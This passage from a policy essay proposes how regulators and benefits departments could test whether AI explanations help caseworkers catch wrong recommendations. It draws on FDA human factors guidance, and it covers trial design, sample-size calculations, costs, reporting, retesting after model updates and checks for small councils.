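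Most of these tricks have a known remedy. The provider should register its plan before the test and report every test it runs, and an independent body should choose the claims and the participants. The rule could read:

*A provider that relies on explanations to reduce the harm from wrong recommendations must show, in a registered test with the intended users at a realistic workload, that they reject more wrong recommendations with the explanation than without it. The provider must also report any change in how often they accept right recommendations.*

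The regulator would set the minimum gain for each use. A provider that didn't count explanations as a safeguard could skip the test but would have to control the risk another way. One system could fall under more than one rule, since a claimant may be entitled to reasons whether or not those reasons help the caseworker.

### A precedent from medical devices

FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains how a manufacturer can test people and a device together. The manufacturer first describes who will use the device, where, and with what training. It then identifies the critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. Designers test early versions to find problems, and a final validation test checks whether people can use the finished device safely.

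The FDA tells manufacturers to give more weight to the severity of a possible error than to its probability. The frequency of a given mistake is very hard to estimate, and many mistakes are discovered only by watching people use the device. The same approach suits AI advice. If accepting a wrong recommendation could seriously harm a patient, checking the recommendation is a critical task, even if nobody knows how often doctors will fail at it.

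The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers can meet the law's requirements in other ways. In May 2026 the FDA added a final guidance on what to submit. As Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, explains, the agency sorts submissions into three categories:

- For some modified devices, a short summary of the evaluation is enough.
- If a device has no critical tasks, or a change doesn't affect them, the manufacturer gives its reasons for saying so.
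- In the most demanding category, the manufacturer submits a full report with a validation test.

A device with critical tasks doesn't automatically fall into the third category, because the manufacturer can point to a history of safe use, a simple interface or adequate existing safeguards. Lenz expects companies and the agency to disagree about these judgements, and advises companies to have test results ready anyway. Under a similar system for AI, a town that uses software to sort email wouldn't have to run a trial, but a benefits office probably would.

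The FDA's validation test is an incomplete precedent because it is meant to find dangerous mistakes, and watching people use the finished device is enough for that. A test of explanations also needs a comparison group that gets the AI's support without the explanations.

### A test for a benefits office

Suppose a government department expects its caseworkers to catch the housing benefit system's errors by reading the reasons it gives. The department first has to specify the decision, including how much worse it is to refuse a valid claim than to pay an invalid one. The next step Guo and colleagues recommend is a pilot without explanations. If 20 caseworkers who see only the system's recommendations already catch nearly every error, explanations can't add much. If they often miss cases in which the system overlooked a rent increase, the designers know what the explanation should draw attention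 to.

For the main test, the department randomly assigns working caseworkers to two groups. Both groups see the same claims and recommendations, but only one also sees the reasons. The claims are already closed, so a mistake can't harm a claimant, and independent experts have checked the correct outcome of each one. Each caseworker judges 100 claims over four working days, with the usual targets and interruptions. They get the same warnings about errors that staff will get in real use, and no others.

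The system's recommendation is wrong on ten of the 100 claims. Some of these errors should be real ones found on appeal. An independent team plants the rest, for instance by having the system treat a monthly wage as a weekly one. Each caseworker gets a different set of ten errors from a larger pool, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusually easy or hard ones.

If caseworkers catch half of the errors without explanations, and the department wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%, the number of judgements of wrong advice needed in each group is

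*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.5, *p*₂ is 0.6 and the constants are the same as in the earlier sample-size formula. This gives 7.84 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385.

The formula assumes independent judgements, but careful caseworkers catch more errors than hurried ones, so ten judgements from one person carry less information than ten from different people. To correct for this, researchers multiply the required number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wrong recommendations each person sees and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's judgements. With ten wrong recommendations per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 730 judgements, or 73 caseworkers.

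| Wrong recommendations per caseworker | Judgements per group | Caseworkers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 539 | 108 |
| 10 | about 730 | 73 |
| 20 | 1,117 | 56 |

Longer sessions reduce the number of people needed, but at this correlation each group needs at least 39 people, however many claims each person judges. If the correlation were 0.3, a test that gave each person ten wrong recommendations would need about 142 people per group, so it is worth using the pilot to roughly estimate the correlation.

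With 73 people in each group, the test takes 584 working days of staff time. At an assumed staff cost of £200 a day, that is about £117,000, which is a lot for one piece of software. But a system that handles 200,000 claims a year and gets a tenth of them wrong makes 20,000 errors, so a difference of ten percentage points in the share that staff catch amounts to 2,000 wrong decisions a year.

A low error rate makes the test harder to run. If the real system were wrong on only 2% of claims, each caseworker would have to judge 500 claims to see ten errors, which would take 20 days at the same pace. The department could pay for that, or it could plant errors more often than they really occur, though staff may then be more alert in the test than they will be at work.

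A third group could see dummy explanations, such as facts picked at random from the claim. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, random highlighting produced most of the gain that real heatmaps did. If dummy explanations help caseworkers as much as real ones, the benefit doesn't come from the explanations' content. Adding this group would require another 73 people, so it is probably worth doing only for widely used systems.

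### What to report

The department should report how often each group accepted right and wrong recommendations, with an interval around each difference. Both rates matter because explanations can improve one and worsen the other. Suppose explanations raise the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers reject from 50% to 60%, but lower the share of right ones that they accept from 95% to 85%. If 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, each caseworker catches one more error per 100 claims but rejects nine more right recommendations. The department can weigh these effects with the benefit-harm rule given earlier.

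It should also report how long each claim took. An explanation that adds 30 seconds per claim would add about 1,700 hours over 200,000 claims. Otherwise, a manager could adopt a system that passed the test and then give staff less time than they need to use it.

Average results can hide harm to particular groups. Explanations might help staff catch errors in ordinary claims but lead them to miss errors in claims from disabled people, whose entitlements are more complicated. They might also affect new and experienced staff differently. The department should choose two or three comparisons between groups in advance and predict the direction of each difference, as Guyatt and colleagues recommend. It should interpret the results cautiously, because testing whether the gain differs by ten points between new and experienced staff takes about four times as many caseworkers as the main test. A smaller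 test can detect a very large difference, but it can't show that all groups benefit equally.

### When to test again

The FDA's 2026 guidance includes a flowchart for changes to existing devices. According to Lenz, it covers changes to the interface, users, purpose, setting, training and labelling, and whether any of these changes create or affect a critical task. A benefits department could use much the same list, and repeat the test if it gave the system to untrained temporary staff, began using it for disability benefits or replaced a list of reasons with a chat assistant.

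For AI, the list should also include updates to the model, which can change the mistakes the system makes without changing anything on the screen. Caseworkers who have learned that the system often misreads self-employed income may keep checking for that when the new version misses rent increases instead. After every update, the provider can run the old and new versions on the same claims and compare their errors and explanations. This takes no staff time, and only a substantial change would require a new test on people.

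Between tests, the department can monitor staff by adding closed claims with wrong recommendations to their normal work. If 100 caseworkers each get one a month, the department will collect 1,200 judgements in a year. That is enough to estimate the share of errors they catch to within about four percentage points, allowing for the same correlation as before. The software has to intercept these claims before anyone pays or refuses them.

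Staff should know that the department does this, though not which claims are tests. Managers shouldn't use the results to discipline individuals. One test claim a month provides very little information about one person, and people who fear punishment for missing an error may start rejecting good recommendations.

### Offices too small to run a trial

A council with eight caseworkers can't run this test, because eight people are too few no matter how many claims they handle. The duty should therefore fall mainly on the provider, which can spread the cost over all its customers. Councils could also share a test. Ten councils with 15 caseworkers each would have 150, just enough for the two groups. If each council randomly assigned its own staff to the groups, differences between councils would not distort the comparison.

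Before a council relies on a shared test, it needs to judge whether the result applies to its own office. The GRADE questions about indirectness work well for this. The council can check whether its staff have similar training to those in the test and handle the same kinds of claims, at the same pace, with the same version of the system. If its caseworkers handle twice as many claims a day, the test gives it only indirect evidence. Green raised the same concern about differences between workplaces.

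The council can also run a small local check. If its eight caseworkers each judge ten planted errors, it can estimate the share they catch to within about 15 percentage points. This would reveal a serious problem, such as staff catching 25% of errors when the shared test found 60%, but it wouldn't show whether the explanation helps.

Some small organisations will use a system that nobody has tested. They could use it for tasks where a mistake does little harm, or have someone decide each claim before seeing the system's recommendation. They shouldn't tell the regulator that the explanation makes an error-prone system safe.

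### Do people behave the same way at work?

People who know that researchers are watching may read explanations they would skip on a busy day. A test also can't fully reproduce pressure from managers, boredom or years of working with the same system. These are good reasons to be cautious about a pass, but a failure is more informative. If caseworkers don't catch more errors when they have every reason to read the explanations carefully, they are unlikely to do so when they are tired and behind schedule.

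Testing in the office at the normal pace removes some of the difference, and a staggered introduction can remove more. The department would switch on explanations in different offices in a random order over several months, and auditors who didn't know which offices had them would recheck a random sample of decisions. This measures ordinary behaviour on real claims. But if the system is wrong on 2% of claims, auditors would have to recheck about 50 claims to find each error, so a staggered introduction is much slower than a test with planted errors. It works best as a follow-up for systems that have already passed that test.

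### When a test shows no benefit

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't always show that an explanation is useless. In the benefits test, the interval would extend about seven points either side of the result. If caseworkers caught one percentage point more errors with explanations, the true effect could be anything from a loss of six points to a gain of eight, which rules out the ten-point gain the department was hoping for. If they caught six points more, the interval would run from −1 to 13, which includes both no effect and the ten-point gain. The department would then need a larger test, and in the meantime it shouldn't count the explanation as a safeguard.

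The response to a clear failure should depend on the explanation's purpose. If the department relied on the explanation to help caseworkers catch errors, it needs another safeguard, such as a second independent decision on high-risk claims, or it should limit the system to simpler claims. It could leave the explanation on the screen if staff find it useful and it does no harm. If the explanation made caseworkers accept more wrong recommendations, the department should remove it from the screen where they make decisions.

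Claimants should still get their reasons. The test measured only whether caseworkers could find the AI's errors. A different test is needed to show whether claimants can find mistakes in their own records. In that test, people would receive a decision letter about circumstances they know well and try to find what the office got wrong. If most of them can't, the department should still send letters, but it should rewrite them, attach the data it used or offer help from an adviser.

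An explanation meant for inspectors should be tested on a system with planted faults, such as a hidden penalty for foreign names. If inspectors find no more faults with the explanation than without it, the regulator should focus on running the system on test cases instead. The provider should still have to keep accurate technical records, because inspectors need them to design those cases.
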